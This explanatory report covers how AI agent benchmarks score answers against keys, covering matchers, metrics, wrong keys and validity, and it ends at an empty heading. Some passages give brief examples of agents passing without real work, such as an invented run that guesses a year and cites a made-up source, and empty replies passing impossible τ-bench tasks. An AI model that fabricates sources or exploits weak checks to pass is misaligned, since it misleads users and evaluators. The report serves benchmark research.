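# How language-model agents are scored against an answer key, and why unchecked answers can pass

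## What an answer key is and what a pass records

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers, companies and governments use to measure what AI systems can do and to compare them. Many benchmarks now test agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web search or a command line. A common way to score an agent is to look only at its final output. For each task, the benchmark stores an output that counts as correct, called the answer key. A program or a second model compares the agent's output with the answer key and records a pass or a fail. Researchers also call the answer key the reference, the gold answer, the target or the ground truth.

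Scoring against a key is one form of automated evaluation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses that term for evaluations that score individual items without direct human judgement of correctness. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes automated benchmarks as a common instrument that is particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources but cannot meet every aim of evaluation. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes checks by program as fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug. It says their main weakness is that they reject valid answers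 that depart from the expected pattern.

### One task, from prompt to score

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions for general-purpose AI assistants and includes a record of how the model GPT-4 answered one of them. The prompt's general instruction told the model to report its thoughts and finish with a line headed "FINAL ANSWER", containing a number, as few words as possible, or a comma-separated list. Its task came with a spreadsheet of a fast-food chain's sales and asked for the chain's total food sales, excluding drinks, in dollars to two decimal places.

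GPT-4, which had a code interpreter, wrote a few lines of Python. The code loaded the file, added up the columns for burgers, hot dogs, salads, fries and ice cream but not soda, and formatted the sum. The final line gave 89706.00 dollars, which matched the key, and the printed example ends with a tick.

The saved record of the agent's steps, tool calls and messages is its trajectory, also called a transcript or trace. The matcher is the procedure that compares the output with the key. GAIA's matcher is a short program that cleans up the format of the final answer, according to whether the key is a number, a string or a list, and then tests whether the two are the same. The comparison does not use the Python code. If GPT-4 had included the soda by mistake and left out another item of exactly the same value, its answer would still have been marked correct.

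In symbols, let y be the agent's final output on a task and k the key. The score of that task is

s(y, k) = 1 if the matcher accepts y against k, and 0 otherwise.

Over n tasks, the pass rate is the average of these scores:

pass rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built for professional work, distinguishes the evaluation method, which produces a judgment for each task, from the metric, which aggregates those judgments. The metric cannot recover any information that the evaluation method discards.

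Working software follows the formulas closely. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, maintains an evaluation framework named Inspect. An example in UK AISI's *multiple scorers* implements the first formula in one line of code, which gives 1 if the key occurs anywhere in the output, ignoring capitalization, and 0 otherwise. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* defines accuracy as the proportion of answers that are correct, which is the pass rate. It also allows a score of 0.5 for a partly correct answer. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran 14 language models on GAIA's 165 public questions, reports the pass rate in a column headed "Accuracy", where 64.8% means 107 passes and 58 fails.

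### Kinds of key, and how common exact matching is

The form of the key determines what a matcher can compare. The simplest key is a short text. In the opening example of UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, the question asks for the capital of France and the key is "Paris". A numeric key works much the same way. One GAIA question asks how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial, and the key is 90. For a multiple-choice question, the key is the letter of the correct option, or several letters if more than one option is correct.

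When a task requires the agent to change something, a sentence makes a poor key. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say that it has booked a flight, but what matters is whether a reservation exists in the database. The key for such a task is an end state, which is the condition the database, files or website should be in when the agent stops.

Programming benchmarks often store a test suite. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives agents reported bugs from public software projects, and an agent passes if its fix makes the failing tests succeed without breaking tests that succeeded before. A test suite is an answer key in a looser sense, because the agent's code only has to behave as the tests require and doesn't have to match a stored solution.

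In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the best count of how often benchmarks use exact comparison. Their subject was construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for the claim people base on it. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences for language-model benchmarks, then screened the results with a model and then by hand, which left 445 benchmarks for 29 expert reviewers to code. Exact match was the most common metric. 81.3% of the benchmarks used it at least in part, and 40.7% used nothing else. Soft matching, which starts from a single correct answer but allows partial credit, was next at 20.9%. A language model served as judge in 17.1% of the benchmarks and was the sole metric in 3.1%.

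These figures come from a review of papers published from 2018 to 2024, which leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Reviewers' judgments also varied. On a random sample of 46 papers that two people coded, agreement corrected for chance averaged 0.52 across all the questions, where 1 would be perfect. The main limitation for this report is that the review covers language-model benchmarks in general, and only some of those test agents.

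Agent benchmarks use a wider mix of scoring methods. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten widely used ones. They describe four as comparing answers or strings, four as running program tests, three as comparing end states, and one as measuring quality against a baseline; two of the ten compare both answers or strings and end states. An agent's pass rate therefore does not necessarily rest on matching text, though most of these benchmarks still use a fixed rule to score the agent. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reports the same of three out of four agent benchmarks, and notes that a single deterministic rule leaves no second rater whose disagreement might reveal a mistake.

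Ease of comparison also influences which tasks a benchmark includes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate grading can lead evaluators to favour abilities that a machine can easily score over the ability they set out to measure.

### Four runs at one question

The following example is invented. An agent receives the question in which year a certain museum wing opened, and an instruction to finish with a line that holds only the answer. The key is 1987, and the matcher tests whether the final line is identical to the key. Four runs end like this:

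| Run | What the agent did | Final line | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Found the year in an archive | 1987 | 1 |
| B | Guessed the year and cited an invented source | 1987 | 1 |
| C | Reported that it could not find the year | Could not find the year | 0 |
| D | Stated a wrong year with confidence | 1986 | 0 |

The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, but anyone who read the four trajectories would rank the runs quite differently. In run A, the agent did the research. In run B, it got the right year by luck and attached a false citation, which could mislead a user who wanted to look further. The final lines of A and B are the same four characters, so a matcher that receives only those lines cannot distinguish the two runs.

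B is an unsupported pass, meaning that the answer matches the key although nothing the agent read or computed establishes it. It is not a false accept, which is a pass recorded for a wrong output, because the wing did open in 1987. A false reject is a fail recorded for a right output, as would happen if an agent wrote "nineteen eighty-seven" and the matcher accepted only digits. False accepts and false rejects are both wrong verdicts on the output. A better matcher would not remove an unsupported pass, because the verdict on the output is already correct.

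In run C the agent abstains, saying that it does not know or could not find the answer, which leaves the user free to look elsewhere, whereas in run D it gives the user a wrong date. Under the usual rule both score zero. UK AISI documents that in Inspect any reply that fails to match, even an empty one, contributes 0.0 to the default metrics, although the log separately records that there was no response. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, an incorrect answer also stays in the denominator, so C lowers the pass rate as much as D, and an agent that does not know the answer cannot score lower by guessing than by abstaining.

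The same problem remains when runs are averaged into a pass rate. Suppose one agent answers a hundred such questions with sixty runs like A and forty like C, and another with sixty like B and forty like D. Both have a pass rate of 60%, although the first is a careful researcher with limited abilities and the second is unusable for any purpose that depends on evidence.

Luck alone, however, would be unlikely to bring the second agent to sixty passes. If every question had ten equally plausible years, guessing would produce about ten passes in a hundred. More precise keys, such as a total of 89706.00 dollars, are much harder to guess. Mialon and colleagues chose questions with several steps and precise answers partly for this reason. They contrast these questions with multiple choice, where faulty reasoning can more easily lead to the correct option.

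Repeated trials also help guard against lucky passes. Anthropic describes a stricter metric that requires an agent to pass all of several trials at the same task. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time would pass three trials in a row about 42% of the time, while an agent that picks one of ten possible years at random each time would do so once in a thousand.

Neither measure addresses memory. A model may have seen the year during training and repeat it in every trial without opening an archive, and it may still invent the citation. Mialon and colleagues accept that an assistant can answer some of their questions from memorised evidence as well as from a web search. They count being able to check the reasoning trace as one safeguard against contamination, but the score does not include that check, so a person has to do it. Researchers therefore have to examine trajectories to measure how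 often agents pass as run B did.

Confident wording, however, does not raise the score under a strict exact match. D scores no higher than C for sounding sure, and a bare "1987" scores the same as a well-written page that ends in "1987". The comparison ignores how the agent reached its answer. It also ignores style, which is an advantage over a reader whom good prose might impress.

Looser matchers lose some of that advantage. If the rule checks only whether "1987" occurs somewhere in the output, an agent can pass with "1985, 1986 or 1987" or "certainly not 1987". Zhu and colleagues warn benchmark developers about both lists of every possible answer and negations. A language model acting as judge can make other mistakes. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, they found a judge that marked an empty reply correct when the key was "N/A".

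### Outcome validity and task validity

Zhu and colleagues propose two conditions that a pass should meet, which help explain what is wrong with a pass like B's. Later benchmarks such as *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on scientific visualisation, have adopted both conditions.

*Outcome validity* holds when a recorded pass means the agent did the task. SWE-bench Verified can fail this condition because a faulty repair sometimes passes an incomplete set of tests.

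*Task validity* means that an agent can do a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to test. A task is invalid if an agent without that ability can do it by a shortcut, or if a broken tool or mistaken instruction makes it impossible even for a capable agent.

Two conditions must hold before a high pass rate can show that an agent is capable. Success at the task must go with having the ability, and a pass must go with success at the task. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and found flaws in outcome validity in seven and flaws in task validity in seven.

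The best-known case from Zhu and colleagues shows that the two conditions can be hard to separate in practice. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The correct end state for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns empty replies passes all of them without knowing the airline's rules. They use this as their example of failed task validity, but they also count it against the benchmark's matching, because the key is so trivial that doing nothing satisfies it.

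Run B raises the same difficulty. If the task is to name the year, B did it and the pass is accurate, but task validity fails because an agent with no skill at archival research succeeded. If the task is to establish the year from sources, B did not do it, and the pass violates outcome validity. The benchmark's developers have to decide and state which task they mean, because the key "1987" fits both.

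Runs C and D were both correctly marked as fails, because neither agent did the task under any interpretation of it. A benchmark could fully satisfy outcome validity and task validity and still give both an honest abstention and a confident error a score of zero. Its developers would have to change the scoring rule to distinguish them.

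## How keys are written, and how often they are wrong

A pass can show that the agent did the task only if the key is correct, and a person has to write the key. For a question-and-answer benchmark, developers usually choose a question with one short, stable answer, have a second person answer it independently, drop it if current models already solve it, and review any dispute. Some developers follow these steps much more carefully than others. Checks have found faults in about 3% of the questions in one well-known benchmark and 42% in another.

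### Making sure there is only one answer

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI made SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. SimpleQA tests what a model knows rather than how an agent works, but its developers documented each step of writing its answer key.

A human annotator wrote each question and its answer, and linked to a web page that supported the answer. The wording had to allow only one correct answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has two correct answers, Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin, so the annotator had to ask for the city or the company. A question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season, because a later season could change the answer. Annotators also read four answers from OpenAI models to each question and dropped the question if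 all four were correct.

A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the annotators' sources came from at least two different websites. As a last check, a third annotator answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions from the finished set. An automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and found that the grader had misjudged 15 and that the third annotator had answered incompletely or misread a source in another 13. The remaining 28 questions were faulty, an error rate of about 3%. Some were ambiguous, for example about whether a distance meant driving or flying. Others had reputable sources that contradicted each other, or more than one correct answer. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for instance, appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014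 and 2015.

This method cannot detect a mistake that all three annotators copied from the same source. That could have happened, because Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the questions.

### Questions that are hard to answer and easy to check

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions for agents that search the web. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), its developers had people write questions that are hard to solve but have short, easily verified answers. For example, a writer might start from an obscure television series, list several facts about it and ask for the title. An agent may have to search through thousands of series, but someone who already has the title only has to check it against the facts. BrowseComp's developers also confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent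 could not solve the questions.

Checking a known answer in this way confirms that the title fits the clues, but another title might fit them too. An agent that found the other title would fail despite giving a valid answer.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 public questions, mostly at graduate level, from nearly 1,000 contributors. Contributors had to supply an answer and a detailed solution with each question. About three quarters of the questions require an exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice with at least five options. The best questions earned prizes from a $500,000 fund.

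Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam first had to try their questions on several leading models. A question went forward only if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this filter. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews, and organisers and trained experts made the final selection. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper that appeared in *Nature*, reports an intermediate pool of 6,000 candidates and a set that the organisers keep private. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, the public could report errors until 21 March 2025, and the organisers replaced the removed questions before they finalised the set on 3 April.

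HLE's reviewers graded submissions that already contained an answer and solution, so they could approve a wrong key without working out the right one. In SimpleQA, a second annotator had to answer each question without help, so a wrong key would usually show up as a disagreement.

### How much a match proves

Keys that are hard to guess provide the best case for key-based scoring. Let p be the share of tasks on which an agent works out the correct answer, and g the chance that a guess matches the key. If the agent guesses on every other task, then

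expected pass rate = p + (1 − p)g,

and the share of its passes that rest on real work is

p / (p + (1 − p)g).

For an agent that can work out one answer in five, the formulas give:

| Key | Chance of a lucky match | Expected pass rate | Passes that rest on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four options | 1 in 4 | 40% | 50% |
| A year in a known decade | 1 in 10 | 28% | 71% |
| A six-digit whole number | 1 in 900,000 | 20% | over 99.999% |

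On the four-option test, half of the agent's passes are lucky guesses. On the six-digit test, it would pass by luck about once for every 225,000 passes it earned. A single match on a large integer is therefore much stronger evidence of real work than a match on a multiple-choice question.

The table assumes that all possible answers are equally likely, so a numeric format is not enough to prevent guessing. One of HLE's sample questions is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports, and only a few numbers are plausible. FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems, comes closer to meeting the table's assumption. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, explains in the benchmark's documentation, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that an agent submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often an integer or a symbolic expression.

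With keys like these, a benchmark can pose problems that take a specialist hours or days and still score the answers in seconds. The people who run it don't need to be able to solve the problems. As with any exact match, the verdict is repeatable and doesn't depend on how well the answer is written. If someone finds an error in a key, the developers can correct it and rescore every saved answer. Running the agent can still be expensive. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* introduces a 120-question version of BrowseComp because the full set costs too much for many academic laboratories to run. But scoring with a key avoids the further cost of reading every trajectory.

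All this rules out luck, but an agent can still match a large integer without the required reasoning, for instance if it has memorised the answer. The *Nature* version of the HLE paper lists models released after the benchmark separately, because their developers had access to the questions. Epoch AI has published only twelve FrontierMath problems and tests models on the others, but OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset.

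An agent may also take a shortcut that it cannot justify. Suppose a problem asks for the number of ways to arrange 30 objects under some rule. The agent writes a program to count the arrangements for one to six objects, finds a formula that fits and applies it to 30. If the formula is right, the agent gets the correct answer, a very large number, and passes without a proof. When a model reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning, HLE's organisers encouraged contributors to alter the question, for example by changing the number of options. More options make a lucky guess less likely, but they don't stop an agent from passing with an unproved method that happens to work.

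### Why difficult questions can collect wrong keys

Dropping the questions that models solve makes a benchmark harder, but it can also raise the share of questions with wrong answers in the key. A question stays in when the models' answers differ from the key, which happens when the models are wrong, but also when they are right and the key is wrong.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 30 of which have wrong keys, and the models correctly answer 80% of the other 970. The filter removes those 776 questions and leaves 194. If no model happens to match a wrong key, all 30 faulty questions also remain, and the share of wrong keys rises from 3% to 13%. If the models correctly answered 95% of the 970, the share would rise to 38%, so the problem grows as models improve.

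*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about images in which ten people answered each question. It called an official answer disputed if no more than three of the ten had given it. By this measure, 13% of all questions had a disputed answer, compared with 53% of the questions that every model failed. However, selecting questions that models fail does not always increase disagreement. AdVQA, a benchmark built from questions that models had answered incorrectly, had less disagreement among annotators than VQA v2, contrary to what the researchers expected.

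### What later checks found

MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects on which leading models had passed 90% by early 2025. In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used agreement among models to search for wrong answer keys. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Yue and Vance gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and selected the 69 on which all 12 models gave the same answer but it differed from the key. They could resolve 63 of these, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' shared answer was right in 61 cases. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the other.

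One question was about importing a Chinese-made entertainment system into the United States. According to the key, both net exports and GDP would fall. The models answered that net exports would fall and GDP would stay the same. They were right, because the purchase adds as much to domestic spending as it subtracts from net exports.

The figure of 63 out of 69 measures how well the search worked, not MMLU's error rate. The 63 wrong keys are 1.2% of the questions tested, and the search misses any wrong key that even one model matches. An earlier project, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), provides a way to estimate how many it missed. Its annotators re-checked samples from 30 MMLU subjects, consulting a question's original source where they could find it, and recorded wrong keys and questions with no correct option. They had already corrected 85 of the keys in Yue and Vance's comparison, but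 the 12 models unanimously rejected only 34 of the original keys, so the search would have missed the other 51, or 60%. If it missed the same proportion among the questions the earlier project did not cover, where it found 29 new errors, the 5,406 questions would contain roughly 160 wrong keys, or about 3%. This extrapolated rate is close to the rate for SimpleQA.

Agreement among models is a good reason to check a key, but it can't replace the check. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models were both wrong about an image question, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the pairing of questions. In medicine, *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that when eight candidate answers all agreed, the shared answer was wrong in 13–22% of cases on three benchmarks and in 79% on a fourth, which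 was written to challenge experts. Yue and Vance probably did so well because models have largely mastered MMLU. On a test that models mostly fail, a unanimous objection to the key is more likely to be a shared mistake.

FrontierMath had many more faults, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted its problems. On 12 June 2026, after an AI-assisted review, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The changes affected 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest set. In its changelog, Epoch AI does not separate wrong answers from faulty problem statements, so the share of wrong keys may be well below 42%. Scores from before and after the update come from different tests, so a higher score after it could reflect a corrected key rather than a better model.

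The dispute over HLE began with its chemistry and biology questions. In July 2025, months after the organisers had finalised the set, FutureHouse, which builds agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of 321 text-only questions. It used one of its agents and independent experts to check the answers (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, a likely reason is that HLE's experts had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

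A conflict with a published paper does not prove that a key is wrong, because papers contain errors too and HLE's rules allowed contributors to draw on unpublished research. But the organisers' own estimates were similar. They put expert disagreement on a health-focused subset at 18%, or 25% when counted another way. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of the 99 questions its researchers reviewed closely had a key that was incorrect or physically impossible. The researchers also rejected questions with several defensible answers. One, on metal fatigue, required an assumption about the maximum number of load cycles. The key assumed ten million, although one million is equally standard.

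*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest revision so far. Outside experts judged each question, answer and solution, several models attempted each question eight times, and internal reviewers then approved 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and a final panel chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain. Some of the revised questions had a fault only in the written solution, which does not affect scoring, so these figures do not mean that nearly three quarters of HLE's keys were wrong.

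After Zhai and colleagues changed the wording or key of some questions, models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on them. This gain calls for some caution because models' answers helped identify suspicious questions and suggest repairs. Some new keys may therefore reflect what models tend to answer, although human experts had the final say. Another reason for caution is that the researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those they tested.

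### What wrong keys do to scores

One of the questions that Zhai and colleagues corrected shows how a wrong key causes errors in both directions. It concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The probability of acceptance is

r = min(1, P_target / P_draft),

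where the two probabilities are those that the checking model and the drafting model assign to the piece of text. For identical models the ratio is 1, so the correct answer is exactly 1. The key was "less than 1", because the writer had confused the theory with small numerical differences between routines on a graphics chip. An agent that applied the formula correctly would fail, which is a false reject. An agent that made the same mistake as the writer would pass, which is a false accept.

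Over a whole benchmark, wrong keys impose a ceiling. Let e be the share of keys that are wrong, a the agent's accuracy on questions with correct keys, and m the share of wrong keys that it matches. Then

expected score = a(1 − e) + me.

With 5% wrong keys, an agent that is always right has a = 1 and m = 0, and scores 95%. An agent that is right on 96% of the soundly keyed questions but repeats the key writer's mistake on all the others scores 0.96 × 95% + 5% = 96.2%, and ranks higher. It would still rank higher if it matched only a little over three quarters of the wrong keys. Among agents that score near 95%, a higher score may therefore mean that an agent is better at reproducing the benchmark's errors. If FutureHouse's figure for HLE is right, an agent that was always right would have scored only about 71% on its text-only chemistry and biology questions.

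Comparisons between models are often more robust than the scores themselves, because wrong keys tend to lower every model's score. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys of 612 medical questions without seeing other models' answers. The set included a comparison group of 60 questions that all 12 tested models had solved. Claude's objections to 125 questions held up on a second check. Removing those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and changed the ranking only between two DeepSeek models that had been tied. The result still depends on one model's judgment, and the researchers have released the flagged questions for clinicians to review. Relatively few of the flagged keys were plainly wrong. Among the 60 flagged questions on which the leading models had disagreed, Claude rated 39 ambiguous and 4 wrong.

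HLE had more errors, but correcting them did not change the models' ranking on the full set of text questions. It did change the gaps between models: DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5 points and Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5% and overtook Gemini 3 Pro, which rose from 19.0% to 48.9%.

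## Matching answers by text and number

Even with a correct key, the matcher must determine whether the agent's output gives the same answer. A rule-based matcher extracts the final answer from the output, normalises the answer and the key to remove trivial differences, and compares the results. An error at any step can cause the matcher to reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one.

### Extracting and normalising the answer

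The easiest way to find the final answer is to tell the agent to put a fixed phrase in front of it. GAIA uses "FINAL ANSWER:", and *BOS Summary* (2026), which tests language models on questions about a text, takes whatever follows "Answer:". Some matchers instead search the output for likely answers. One open-source matcher for mathematics, documented in Ecosyste.ms' *Math-Verify*, tries a series of text patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general, and prefers the last match in the output.

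Normalisation then removes differences that should not matter. The usual procedure, which *BOS Summary* follows, converts both texts to lowercase, deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and reduces repeated spaces to one. "The Treaty of Ghent." and "treaty of Ghent" become identical. The procedure depends on the language, so *FQuAD* (2020), a French benchmark, replaces the three English articles with ten French forms.

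These rules cover only the differences that a developer foresaw. In *Quasar* (2017), a benchmark of trivia questions, human testers lost credit for entering "0" when the key was "zero". Normalisation can also remove too much. Math-Verify reduces "10 cm" to 10, which helps when the key is a bare number, but a matcher that drops units from both sides will accept 10 centimetres for 10 metres.

### GAIA's scorer, step by step

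Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, publishes the code of GAIA's scorer. The function applies one of three rules, depending on the form of the key:

1. If the key is a number, the function deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the answer, converts it to a number and tests whether the two are equal. If the conversion fails, it substitutes infinity, so the answer fails.
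2. If the key contains a comma or semicolon, the function splits both texts into lists at those marks. The lists must have the same length, and each item must match the item in the same position.
3. Otherwise, the function deletes all spaces and punctuation from both texts, converts them to lowercase and tests whether they are identical.

For the fast-food total of 89706.00 dollars, "$89,706" passes, but "89706.01" fails because the function requires the numbers to be equal. "90 patients" fails against a key of 90 because the function cannot convert the phrase to a number. "25%" becomes 25 and fails against a key of 0.25. A list with the correct items also fails if their order differs from the key.

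Deleting spaces lets "sea gull" match "seagull", an example from a comment in the code. Deleting periods can also make different answers match. If the key were the software version "1.10.2", the wrong answer "11.0.2" would pass because both become "1102".

GAIA's official scoring function does not remove articles such as "the", so "the Louvre" is marked wrong when the answer key says "Louvre". Yet *Memento* (2025), which describes an agent tested on GAIA, lists article removal among the normalisation steps. Either the paper's description is inaccurate or its scores come from a slightly more lenient rule. The evaluation toolkit EvalScope avoids this uncertainty by copying the official scorer verbatim.

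### Exact match and token F1

The standard definitions of exact match and token F1 come from *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark with more than 100,000 questions. An answer passes exact match if it is identical to any of the question's keys after normalisation.

The SQuAD paper measured how strict exact match is by scoring one person's answers against a key made from other people's answers. Humans scored only 77.0%. Most mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", rather than real disagreement.

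Token F1 gives partial credit. It splits both texts into tokens, which here are simply words and numbers, and counts how many they share:

precision P = shared tokens / tokens in the answer

recall R = shared tokens / tokens in the key

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the texts share no tokens, F1 is 0. If a question has several keys, the highest F1 counts. The human score on SQuAD rose to 86.8% under this measure.

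Wrong answers sometimes get credit, however. Suppose a question asks which treaty ended the War of 1812, and the key is "Treaty of Ghent".

| Answer | Correct? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Ghent | Yes | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| Treaty of Paris | No | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Treaty of Ghent, signed in December 1814 | Yes | 3/7 | 3/3 | 0.60 |
| Ghent | Yes | 1/1 | 1/3 | 0.50 |

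The wrong treaty scores higher than two correct answers. F1 gives every token the same weight, so "of" counts as much as "Ghent", the only word that identifies the treaty. F1 also ignores word order, so "France invaded Germany" scores 1.00 against "Germany invaded France".

This matters more when a benchmark turns F1 into a pass or fail than it does on SQuAD, where a partial overlap often means that a model chose a slightly longer or shorter phrase from the right sentence. In the software library DSPy, a developer can set a threshold so that any answer whose F1 reaches it passes. With a threshold of 0.5, all four answers in the table pass. At 0.65, the Treaty of Paris passes and both of the other correct answers fail. No threshold accepts the three correct answers and rejects the wrong one.

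*Memento* uses exact match for GAIA but F1 for SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, on the grounds that exact match doesn't allow for the many ways to express an answer. But an agent could average 50% F1 without giving a single correct answer, if each answer shared half its words with the key.

### Substrings and numeric tolerance

Substring matching passes any output that contains the key, so a long answer can pass whether its extra words explain the answer or contradict it. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, uses this method for some questions, as does *WebChoreArena* (2025), which reuses WebArena's scoring.

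Numeric matching converts both sides to numbers and may allow a small difference. A common form accepts an answer y against a key k if

|y − k| ≤ max(a, r × |k|),

where a is an absolute tolerance and r a relative one. The table below returns to the invented museum wing that opened in 1987. Its numeric rule allows a difference of one year and requires the whole answer to be a number.

| Answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Substring | Number, within 1 |
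|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Pass | 1.00 | Pass | Pass |
| It opened in 1987 | Fail | 0.40 | Pass | Fail |
| Nineteen eighty-seven | Fail | 0 | Fail | Fail |
| 1986 or 1987 | Fail | 0.50 | Pass | Fail |
| Not 1987 | Fail | 0.67 | Pass | Fail |
| 1986 | Fail | 0 | Fail | Pass |

Exact match accepts no wrong answers here, but it rejects two correct ones. Substring matching accepts one of those two, but it also accepts a hedge and a flat denial. F1 scores the denial higher than the correct sentence because the denial is shorter.

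Substring matching is even weaker when the key is short. Some tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, have a key as short as "4", which also occurs in "14" and "2024".

The right tolerance depends on what the number stands for. HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution* documents a matcher with a default relative tolerance of one part in a billion. In the formula above, that would allow for a computer's rounding errors but still reject 0.333333 as an answer to 1/3. A tolerance of 1% would accept 0.333333, but it would also accept every year from 1968 to 2006 when the key is 1987. It would also make large numbers much easier to guess. With a key of 500,000, it would accept 10,001 whole numbers, raising the chance that a random six-digit guess passes from 1 in 900,000 to about 1 in 90.

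### Right answers that fail

The largest measured losses come from extraction. Zhu and colleagues cite Math-Verify for the finding that implicit assumptions about answer format lowered scores by 5.3%. That figure probably comes from a comparison in Math-Verify's documentation, where the score on a mathematics dataset is 8.02% with an older matcher and 13.28% with Math-Verify. The difference is 5.3 percentage points, which means the older matcher recorded 40% fewer passes than Math-Verify.

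Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how a public ranking missed answers because of their format. The ranking included 1,324 difficult mathematics problems. Each prompt contained five examples, and models had to copy their ending: "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Many models instead put the answer in a box, a common mathematical notation, so the old matcher found nothing to compare.

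Correct answers in the right format could also be marked wrong. The old matcher could not parse "100%" or an interval, and it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different. Hugging Face replaced it with Math-Verify and rescored all 3,751 models. On average, a model got credit for 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled and Qwen models' scores more than doubled, which changed most of the top 20 in mathematics.

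*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) separates the effect of extraction from that of comparison. Its researchers generated 4,000 answers to 500 problems with the model Qwen3-8B and scored the same answers in three ways:

| Extraction | Comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Text after "Answer:" | Same text after normalisation | 18.55% |
| Text after "Answer:", otherwise the boxed answer | Same text after normalisation | 78.15% |
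| Math-Verify's patterns | Same mathematical value | 96.35% |

Looking for boxed answers added 59.6 points. The third scorer added another 18.2 points, which the researchers attribute mainly to its recognising equal expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5, or √8 and 2√2.

The first scorer may have been right to reject some of the answers it failed. The prompt had told the model to end with a line that began "Answer:". Zhu and colleagues regard breaking a stated format as a true failure, and by that standard 18.55% is an accurate score for a task that includes following the instruction. It is still a poor measure of mathematical ability, which is what readers of a mathematics benchmark want to know.

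These experiments tested models on mathematics problems, but evaluators wrongly fail agents in the same way. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed fails on five benchmarks and judged that the evaluator had wrongly rejected the agent's work in 10.7% of them. On WebArena the share was 21.7% (5 of 23 fails, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 42%), which the paper attributes to answer matching that rejects acceptable behaviour.

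### Near misses on dates and durations

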